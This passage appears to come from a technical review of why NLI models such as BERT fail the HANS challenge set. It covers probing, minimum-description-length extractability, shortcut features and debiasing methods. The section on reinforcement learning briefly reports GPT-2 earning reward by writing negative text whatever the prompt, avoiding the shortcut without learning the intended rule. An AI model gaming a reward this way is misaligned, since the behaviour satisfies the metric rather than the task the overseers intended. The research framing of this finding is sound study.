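|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (2022) | None | 51.6% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (2022) | Several | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | None | 82% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned (2026) | Several | 52.3% |

The Gemma figure is from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, where strengthening several attention heads that help process filler-gap sentences raised it only to 54.9 percent. Without separate scores for entailed and non-entailed items, a result like this could come from the heuristics or from guessing.

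Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which also scored 91 percent on MNLI. It scored 82 percent on HANS, above the crowd workers' 76 and well below the linguists' 97, though the people saw only a sample of the items. When the researchers added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87 percent, but its MNLI score fell to 75. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. A model can therefore score higher on HANS by giving that answer more often, without getting better at inference.

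The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so 82 percent is probably a poor guide to how they would do. Developers of large language models rarely publish NLI scores, as Madaan and colleagues noted. A useful new result would report entailed and non-entailed items separately and give the model no examples from HANS.

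## Why models failed HANS although probes found syntax in them

BERT got most of the non-entailed HANS items wrong, many of which depend on who did what to whom. Yet probes can recover this information from BERT's internal states. Tenney and colleagues (2019) used those states to predict, with over 90 percent accuracy, which noun in a sentence like "The lawyer followed the judge" is the follower and which is the followed. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider conflict between probing studies, which repeatedly found rich linguistic structure in pretrained models, and challenge sets, which repeatedly showed that fine-tuned versions of the same models ignored that structure when making decisions.

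A model does not necessarily use everything that a probe can decode from it. But if the model has the information for a rule that always works, it is still puzzling that fine-tuning produces one that sometimes fails.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) proposed two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS: the representational inadequacy hypothesis and the missed connection hypothesis.

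| | Missing knowledge (representational inadequacy) | Unused knowledge (missed connection) |
|---|---|---|
| Why BERT fails | Its pretrained states lack some of the necessary syntactic information. | It has the information, but few MNLI examples indicate that syntax matters for inference. |
| New training examples needed | Many | Few |
| Effect of training on one construction | Little improvement on others | Improvement on others too |

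The right explanation could differ from one construction to another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's retraining experiment could not distinguish between the explanations, because 30,000 added pairs may be enough to teach BERT a construction from scratch. A better test would use far fewer examples, all of one type.

### Adding a few hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues automatically swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added pairs with the original as the premise and the swapped version as the hypothesis, labeled "neutral". They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs. The middle set is about 0.1 percent of the size of MNLI's training data.

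Some of the pairs contained nonsense ("The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage"), and others were wrongly labeled as non-entailment ("The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer"). Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set and used the 100 earlier runs on plain MNLI as the baseline. The table gives average accuracy on non-entailed HANS items.

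| Non-entailed items | MNLI only | With 101 swaps | With 405 swaps | With 1,215 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| – Subject-object swap | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| – Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| – Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| – Conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| – Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Subsequence, all | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
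| Constituent, all | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84 percent throughout. The perfect score on subject-object swaps is weak evidence by itself for the unused-knowledge explanation, since BERT had just trained on similar pairs. The rise from 33 to 83 percent on relative clauses is stronger evidence. No added pair was designed to teach that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists", and a few hundred swaps could hardly have taught BERT how relative clauses work. The gains on prepositional phrases and conjunctions also support the explanation.

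Min and colleagues attributed BERT's failure on passives to missing knowledge. Even after training on 1,215 passive sentences, BERT got only 1 percent of the non-entailed passives right. Among the subsequence constructions, accuracy on items like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary" rose from 2 to 50 percent, but most of the others improved much less.

Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. In one, Min and colleagues shuffled the words of MNLI premises and hypotheses and assigned random labels, to test whether BERT only needed to learn that scrambled sentences support no inferences. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items was between 19 and 35 percent, which was not a reliable improvement on the 28 percent baseline.

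In the other, they added only passive pairs that were not entailments, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos". These pairs raised accuracy to at most 45 percent, but they should have worked about as well as the swaps if BERT had only needed to learn not to rely on word overlap.

### The cost on entailed items

The swaps also made BERT reject some valid inferences. With subject-object swap items excluded, its accuracy on entailed overlap items fell from 96 to 77 percent, and its overall HANS score rose only from 57 to 62 percent with the largest set. Part of the gain on non-entailed items therefore came from answering "non-entailment" more often. If BERT had become better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed items, the difference between how often it answered "entailment" on each would have grown.

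| Construction | MNLI only: entailed | MNLI only: non-entailed | Difference | 1,215 swaps: entailed | 1,215 swaps: non-entailed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100% | 59% | 41 | 86% | 11% | 75 |
| Relative clause | 99% | 67% | 32 | 89% | 17% | 72 |
| Conjunction | 83% | 55% | 28 | 66% | 19% | 47 |
| Passive | 100% | 99% | 1 | 67% | 87% | −20 |

For relative clauses the difference more than doubled, so the evidence for unused knowledge survives this correction.

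BERT ended up accepting more of the invalid passive inferences than the valid ones, perhaps because of the order of the nouns. The valid inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors" reverses the two nouns, while the invalid inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers" keeps their order. Every added swap reversed the nouns and had the label "neutral", so BERT may have partly learned to reject any hypothesis that reverses them.

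That rule cannot explain all of the improvement. In the relative clause example, "banker" comes before "tourists" in both sentences, and BERT still learned to reject most items of this type. But a model that applied the rule to passives would fail them even if its states represented passives correctly. The low scores on passives are therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they appear.

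### Target features and spurious features

BERT may have knowledge that it doesn't use. Lovering and colleagues proposed that the features a model uses after fine-tuning depend on how easily it could extract each one after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut.

They consider a task with two labels and two features. The target feature $t$ always determines the correct label. The spurious feature $s$ usually accompanies it in the training data but does not determine the label. In one of their tasks, the model has to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. (The verb in these examples is "to wound".)

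| Features present | Example | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | Yes |
| Neither | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | No |
| Spurious only | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | No |
| Target only | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. | Yes |

Sentences with only the spurious feature show that the shortcut is wrong, so Lovering and colleagues measure the evidence against it as the share of such sentences in the training set $D$:

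$$\text{s-only rate}=\frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

The non-entailed overlap items in HANS are examples of this type, because they have the spurious feature (full word overlap) without the target feature (entailment). Such pairs make up only about 0.07 percent of MNLI.

### Extractability as the length of a message

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by description length, a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). Suppose Alice has a model's internal states for many words and the correct label for each, while Bob has only the states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they don't know how states relate to labels, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, that label takes $-\log_2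 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9.

Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the cost must include the effort of learning one. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first block, of $t_1$ labels, at the full price.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses that probe to encode the next block.
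4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

With $p_i$ for the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks, and $S$ blocks in total, the length of the message is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1\mid\text{states})$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels and two possible values:

| Labels sent | Easy property: bits per label | Easy property: total | Hard property: bits per label | Hard property: total |
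|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–300 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 301–1,000 | 0.1 | 70 | 0.4 | 280 |
| **All** | | **230** | | **560** |

A probe trained on all 1,000 labels might reach similar accuracy on the two properties. The message for the hard property is still more than twice as long, because the probe needed more examples to learn that property.

Voita and Titov showed the advantage of minimum description length over accuracy using ELMo, a pretrained language model slightly older than BERT. They trained probes to predict either each word's part of speech or the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task, which a probe can only memorize.

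| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Message, part of speech | Message, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels still needed a much longer message. At layer 2, accuracy differed by only 8 points while the message for the random labels was six times as long. Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which transmits the probe's weights directly, and got similar results.

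To compare two features, Lovering and colleagues divide one message length by the other:

$$\text{relative extractability}=\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

MDL stands for minimum description length. A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract than the shortcut.

### Predicting which feature a model uses

Lovering and colleagues began with an artificial task in which a small LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. There were four target features, from easy to hard:

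| Target feature | Message for the target | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 kilobits | 1.259 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 kilobits | 0.002 |
| Two neighboring numbers are the same | 242 kilobits | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 kilobits | 0.001 |

An s-only rate of 0.1 percent was enough for the LSTM to make no errors on the easiest target feature, but on the hardest it kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

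They then fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM with GloVe word vectors to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The sentences tested subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items such as "ever", and filler-gap dependencies. The researchers paired these target features with spurious ones, including sentence length, the presence of certain words and the tense of the main verb, for a total of 20 combinations. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, and they then added s-only examples at rates from 0 to 50 percent.

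For each combination, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest s-only rate at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. They calculated the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability. A negative correlation means a model needs less evidence when the target feature is easier to extract. Their online summary also gives correlations with the average F-score, where positive values support the hypothesis.

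| Model | Correlation with the evidence needed | Correlation with the average F-score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | 0.14 |

When the target feature was easier than the shortcut, models often learned it without s-only examples, even though the shortcut fit the training data perfectly. They needed many such examples when the target feature was much harder. T5 and BERT could learn all 20 target features when there was no shortcut, so the shortcut kept them from using a feature they were able to learn. The LSTM learned only 11 of the 20 in isolation, which partly explains its less consistent results.

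This is a plausible explanation for why models failed HANS. Word overlap is presumably easier to extract from BERT than who did what to whom, and MNLI contains very little evidence against the overlap rule. The results of Min and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Of the MNLI pairs with full word overlap, about 11 percent contradict the rule. Adding 405 swaps raises that to about 24 percent, and adding 1,215 raises it to about 41 percent. The last two figures assume that all the swaps have full overlap, which is only roughly true because some change the form of the verb. But Lovering and colleagues did not measure either feature's extractability on MNLI, so the explanation remains an extrapolation from simpler tasks.

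### How strong the evidence is

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that a feature's extractability causally affects whether a model uses it. Another property of the feature, such as how many words it depends on, could make it both harder to extract and slower to learn. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model relies on it more after fine-tuning.

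*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that changing the size, color and spatial frequency of image backgrounds affected how readily models learned shortcuts, and that models can rely more on an easily available feature than on a more predictive one. This supports a causal role for availability, although in images rather than text.

The measure of extractability is also unusually close to the outcome it predicts. Lovering and colleagues updated the whole model while training the classifier used to compute the message length, whereas an ordinary probe is trained on frozen states. For the English sentences, that classifier learned to distinguish sentences with both features from those with only the spurious one, which is the same distinction the model has to learn in fine-tuning. A correlation between the number of examples needed in the two cases is therefore less surprising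 than a correlation with a probe on frozen states would be.

It is also unclear whether the successful models learned the target feature. The English test sets had no sentences with the target feature alone, because these were often difficult to generate, so a model could pass by accepting only sentences with both features. In the number task, which had such examples, models learned to recognize sequences with both features when the target feature was hard, but failed on those with the target alone. A high F-score therefore shows that a model no longer relies on the shortcut alone, but not that it learned the intended rule.

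### The same test under reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for the text it produces instead of learning from correct labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in this setting with GPT-2. The model was given the beginning of a film review to continue. The reward was high for positive text if the target feature was present and for negative text if the feature was absent. A second model scored how positive the text was.

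In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a high rating, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. Other tasks used symbols, wording or the number of spaces. For four of the six tasks, the table gives the s-only rate at which GPT-2 began to earn a high reward on spurious-only prompts.

| Target feature | Relative extractability | Evidence needed |
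|---|---|---|
| A dash at the start | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | 0.19 | 50% |

The hypothesis predicts this order, and Cruz and colleagues found similar results with a larger GPT-2 and with a task about toxic text. But they left out runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one pair of features at a time.

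They also tested prompts with only the target feature. More evidence against the shortcut improved the reward on these prompts in the rating task but not in most of the others, where the model may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt. When the target was the number of spaces and the s-only rate was high, the reward also fell on prompts with both features. GPT-2 had apparently learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, so it avoided the shortcut without learning the intended rule.

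### Decodable properties that could not help

Extractability can help predict which of two useful features a model will adopt, but an easily decoded feature need not have a use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training NLI models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help them predict the label. For tense, they kept only the MNLI pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 training pairs. They made a similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

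For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary MNLI samples of equal size. They then froze the models and trained probes on separate sentences in which the property did vary. No word that carried the property appeared in both the probes' training and test sentences, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing words. The table gives results for one of their models, an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its states. Guessing would score 50 percent.

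| Property | Pretrained word vectors: varied | Pretrained word vectors: constant | Random word vectors: varied | Random word vectors: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped during training. Much of their accuracy came from the pretrained GloVe vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy was much lower but still above chance, and again depended little on whether the property had varied in the training data.

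Tense and number were probably not perfectly constant in the datasets, because the automatic method for finding them agreed with reference labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a model to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was noise, but a probe could still detect it from the model's states well above chance. Probe accuracy fell when the model's states had fewer dimensions, so a model with spare capacity may keep information it doesn't need.

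These models were LSTMs and simpler networks, not BERT, but BERT also starts fine-tuning with much information from pretraining. A high probe score after fine-tuning on MNLI could therefore reflect information that remains from pretraining. Ravichander and colleagues think a negative probe result may be more meaningful than a positive one.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that probes on frozen states can predict what fine-tuning will learn. It studies facts instead of syntax. A pretrained model has learned that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. Mehri and Schütze assigned each continent an arbitrary animal name and fine-tuned the model on some of the place-animal pairs, such as Paris–crab, without mentioning continents. They then tested whether the model would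 also answer "crab" for Munich, which requires using what it learned in pretraining about which places share a continent.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to predict the original answers, such as continents, from the frozen states. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of answers and training cases, and how often the names appeared in pretraining text. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers tended to match the probe's top answers.

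A model can therefore output a fact correctly and still fail to use it, and a probe helps predict when this happens. The result avoids the problem of measuring extractability by fine-tuning the model. But it is still a correlation, and the experiment did not include a deliberate shortcut that the model could use instead of the useful information.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, changed the internal states themselves. They pretrained 278 small models, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task about angles, using cities from the Americas or from the rest of the world but never both together. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50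 percent, although the models had performed almost equally well in pretraining.

Yang and Park then trained two of the poor models to imitate a good model's internal states before and during fine-tuning. Their accuracy rose to 27 and 28 percent. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the states raised accuracy from 17 to 90 percent, while adding shuffled coordinates left it at 17. Copying internal states also helped in two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only when the states came from deep layers.

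This is strong evidence that pretrained states affect what a model learns from fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that probes can predict the outcome. The top 10% of models by linear probe score included 7 of the 15 that generalized best, far more than expected by chance, but missed the other 8. Yang and Park also did not run quite the experiment that Lovering and colleagues had suggested, because they changed the whole arrangement of the cities in the model's states rather than the extractability of one feature relative to a shortcut.

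Once a model is trained, probes are a less reliable guide to which information it uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states into many separate features, and ranks the features once by their importance to the probe and once by their importance to the model's answers. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. Removing features important to both changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones.

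States can also affect a model's answer when a probe can read little from them. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this for the states at object positions in the middle layers, from which a linear probe could barely read the count. In the final layers, the probe could read the count easily, but changing those states had little effect on the answer.

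Ravuru and Srivastava's rewording experiment provides the most relevant recent evidence on MNLI itself. Of the ten clues they tested, BERT and RoBERTa both used six, and the three word-overlap clues had the largest effects, averaging 11 to 15 percentage points. BERT also used three clues to contradiction that RoBERTa did not. Since the fine-tuning data contained the same evidence for both models, the difference probably comes from their pretraining, as the extractability account predicts. Testing that account directly would require measuring how easily these clues and the competing syntactic information can be extracted from each model's pretrained states.

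## Debiased models: better HANS scores, more decodable bias

Debiasing is training that discourages a model from relying on a known shortcut, but it can make the shortcut easier to detect in the model's internal states. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) report this effect in BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. The debiased models did much better on the non-entailed items in HANS, but a probe could tell more easily from their states whether a hypothesis used only words from its premise.

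### How product of experts works

Product of experts is a common debiasing method that uses two models during training. A weak model captures the shortcut, and the main model is the one that researchers want to keep. For each label, the method multiplies the weak model's probability $p_b$ by the main model's probability $p_m$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{combined}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p_b+\log p_m)$$

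Training reduces the loss of this combined prediction. Afterwards, researchers discard the weak model and use the main model alone.

Suppose the weak model gives every pair with full word overlap a 90 percent probability of entailment and a 5 percent probability of each other label. Nine of ten such pairs are entailments and the tenth is neutral, which is close to the proportion in MNLI. The table gives the loss (the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability) for a main model with no preference between labels and for one that has learned the same shortcut.

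| Training | Main model | Loss, entailed pair | Loss, neutral pair | Average over the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No preference | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary | Learned the shortcut | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Product of experts | No preference | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Product of experts | Learned the shortcut | 0.01 | 5.79 | 0.58 |

In ordinary training, learning the shortcut cuts the average loss by almost two thirds. With product of experts, the weak model already provides that reduction. If the main model learns the shortcut too, the average loss rises, because the combined prediction becomes far too confident on the neutral pair. To reduce the loss much further, the main model has to learn something that separates the neutral pair from the other nine, such as who did what to whom.

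Mendelson and Belinkov tested two other methods. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability the weak model gives the correct label. With $\gamma=2$, the entailed pairs above would get a weight of 0.01 and the neutral pair a weight of 0.90. Confidence regularization makes a teacher model's predictions less confident on examples where the weak model is confident, then trains the main model to imitate the adjusted predictions.

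Some of their weak models received hand-made features, such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Others were ordinary language models limited in size or training data. One was TinyBERT, which has only 4.4 million parameters, and another was a full-size BERT trained on a small sample of the data. Such limited models tend to pick up shortcuts because they cannot learn much else, so researchers don't need to specify the shortcut in advance.

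### Probing for word overlap

For the probing task, Mendelson and Belinkov took all MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, in any order, and added an equal number of other pairs. A linear probe received BERT's final vector for the whole pair and predicted which of the two groups it came from. They measured extractability as compression, which compares the cost of sending the labels without any help from the states to the description length $L$ of Voita and Titov:

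$$C=\frac{n\log_2 K}{L}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels and $K$ is the number of values a label can take. The overlap task had 18,542 training pairs and two equally common values, so encoding the labels alone takes 18,542 bits. A compression of 3.2 reduces this to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.8 reduces it to about 3,900.

The table gives averages over five runs for the baselines and five of the eight debiased models. "Joint" means the weak model trained alongside the main model instead of beforehand.

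| BERT model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: bits | Overlap: HANS, non-entailed | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 13,200 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 9,800 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 5,800 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 4,000 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 5,200 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
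| Product of experts, TinyBERT, joint | 4.2 | 4,400 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 3,900 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT, joint | 4.9 | 3,800 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Training TinyBERT with debiased focal loss raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 38.9 to 75.3 percent, while the message became a third shorter. The probe's accuracy rose only from 88.8 to 93.6 percent, so compression shows the change more clearly.

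Ordinary fine-tuning had already made overlap much easier to extract, saving about 4,000 bits compared with the pretrained model. Debiasing saved about 2,000 more. The first saving makes sense if overlap helps a model predict MNLI's labels, but it is harder to see why training against the shortcut would make overlap even easier to extract.

The subsequence results follow the same pattern. Even the best debiased model got only 57.6 percent of the non-entailed subsequence items right, so debiasing was far from removing this weakness.

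### How consistent the rise is

On MNLI, compression for both kinds of overlap was higher in all eight debiased models than in the ordinary one. But the models with the largest gains on HANS did not always have the highest compression. The correlation between HANS gain and compression was 0.36 for overlap and 0.63 for subsequences, and with only eight models it would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. A better test was to keep the method fixed and increase $\gamma$ in the focal loss from 1 to 4, which strengthened the debiasing and made overlap easier to extract.

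The results on SNLI were less uniform. Two of seven debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model (4.2 and 4.1, against 4.6), yet their accuracy on non-entailed overlap items rose from 48.4 percent to 62.0 and 55.7 percent. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for negative words in the hypothesis, a clue to contradiction. On MNLI, these words became slightly easier to extract in every debiased model, including some that did no better on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A rise in a shortcut's extractability and an improvement in behavior can therefore each occur without the other.

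To check whether debiasing had made all information easier to extract, Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine other properties and found only small changes. For example, average compression rose from 2.38 to 2.52 for tense and from 1.83 to 1.96 for the subject's number. The rise for overlap was much larger.

### Whether a correct model needs word overlap

A model may have to represent overlap to discount it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that overlap is necessary for many entailments but not sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor". To reject the second hypothesis, a model has to detect that "teacher" is missing from the premise. A good model should therefore combine overlap with other information, such as word order, whereas it can safely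 ignore a clue irrelevant to inference.

Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of clue by adding "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses, 90 percent of them neutral. They trained RoBERTa-large in four ways and probed it for each clue. In balanced data, every label has the same share of examples with and without the clue.

| Training | Compression, word overlap | Compression, "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
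| Balanced data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

With balanced data, the useless clue, "!!", became much harder to extract while overlap did not, as their account predicts. Product of experts had a much weaker effect on "!!", and debiased focal loss had none, so the account only partly explains what these methods do. It also better explains why overlap should remain extractable than why it should become easier to extract.

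An artificial task gave a clearer result. When the correct label depended on whether a sequence contained the number 2, that information stayed easy to extract even if it did not predict the label by itself. When the label didn't depend on it, the information became harder to extract as its correlation with the label fell.

Joshi and colleagues also erased information about overlap from RoBERTa's states by repeatedly removing the direction that a linear probe used. After about 300 rounds, the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had both fallen sharply. Erasing information about "!!" made no significant difference. This supports the view that the model needs information about overlap, although removing hundreds of directions may also have destroyed other useful information.

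They also found that RoBERTa-large got only 56.2 percent of the non-entailed HANS items right, but 93.6 percent of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with high overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a higher HANS score may partly reflect better handling of those constructions rather than less reliance on overlap.

### Whether the shortcut can come back

Another possibility is that debiasing changes how the final classifier uses the states but leaves the shortcut in them for later reuse. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this for gender. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using several ways of debiasing the training data. They then retrained only the final classifier on the original, unbalanced data, keeping the rest of the model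 frozen.

They measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap in the model's accuracy between women and men in that occupation.

| Training data | Compression, gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women per occupation, by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
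| Equal numbers, by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples seemed to reduce bias the most, but most of the bias returned when the classifier was retrained. Gender had remained nearly as extractable from this model as from the ordinary one. Removing gendered words made gender much less extractable, and retraining then changed bias little on the same measure. Not all other measures agreed. On one, retraining raised the bias of the model trained on fewer examples only from 1.22 to 1.32, far below the ordinary model's 9.70.

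Debiasing does not always make gender more extractable. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) reduced gender and racial bias with a version of debiased focal loss, which also reduced the demographic information in the models' states. This fits the distinction Joshi and colleagues draw, since a model can usually identify an occupation without knowing the person's gender but needs to compare words to recognize many entailments.

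### Debiasing without the rise

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, found the same rise in several older methods. Compression for overlap was 2.9 in an ordinary BERT model, 3.9 with product of experts and 4.5 with confidence regularization. Their own method, InterpoLL, avoided it. InterpoLL treats an example as typical if a weak model labels it correctly. It then mixes the typical example's vector with that of an example that has the same label but that the weak model got wrong:

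$$z=(1-\lambda)h_{\text{typical}}+\lambda h_{\text{exception}},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 0.5$$

This weakens the shortcut in the vector that the classifier receives, though the typical example still contributes at least half of that vector. InterpoLL raised the overall HANS score from 62.4 to 75.6 percent, more than any other method tested. Compression was 2.7, compared with 2.9 before, a difference within the spread between runs, so overlap remained about as extractable. A model can therefore improve on HANS without representing overlap more clearly, but this does not show that it could improve without representing overlap at all.

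A similar result comes from *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. *ALVIN* (2024) reports that earlier active-learning methods made overlap and negation easier to extract from NLI models. Its own method, also based on mixing vectors, had the lowest compression, meaning these features were hardest to extract.

### UNMASK: finding shortcuts and testing their use

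A HANS score shows only indirectly how much a debiased model still relies on a shortcut. UNMASK, the system behind the rewording experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava, measures this reliance directly and finds the shortcuts automatically:

1. GPT-4o reads MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
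2. The system repairs or removes faulty code and merges duplicates, which reduced 625 patterns to 172.
3. It looks for patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, then selects the best ten.
4. It rewords sentences to remove each pattern and measures how the model's predictions change.
5. It uses the code for the patterns that pass this test to sort training examples into groups for debiasing.

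Not every pattern passed the rewording test. The strongest association was for pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, which had ten times the odds of contradiction. Removing this pattern had no reliable effect on BERT or RoBERTa. This is weak evidence that the models ignore it, because only 27 rewordings were usable and the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

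Ravuru and Srivastava used the verified patterns in several debiasing methods. The method with the best HANS results combined product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Model and training | HANS, all | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
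| BERT, ordinary | 52.4 ± 1.7% | 9.5 ± 9.8% | 1.4 ± 1.2% | 5.3 ± 0.9% |
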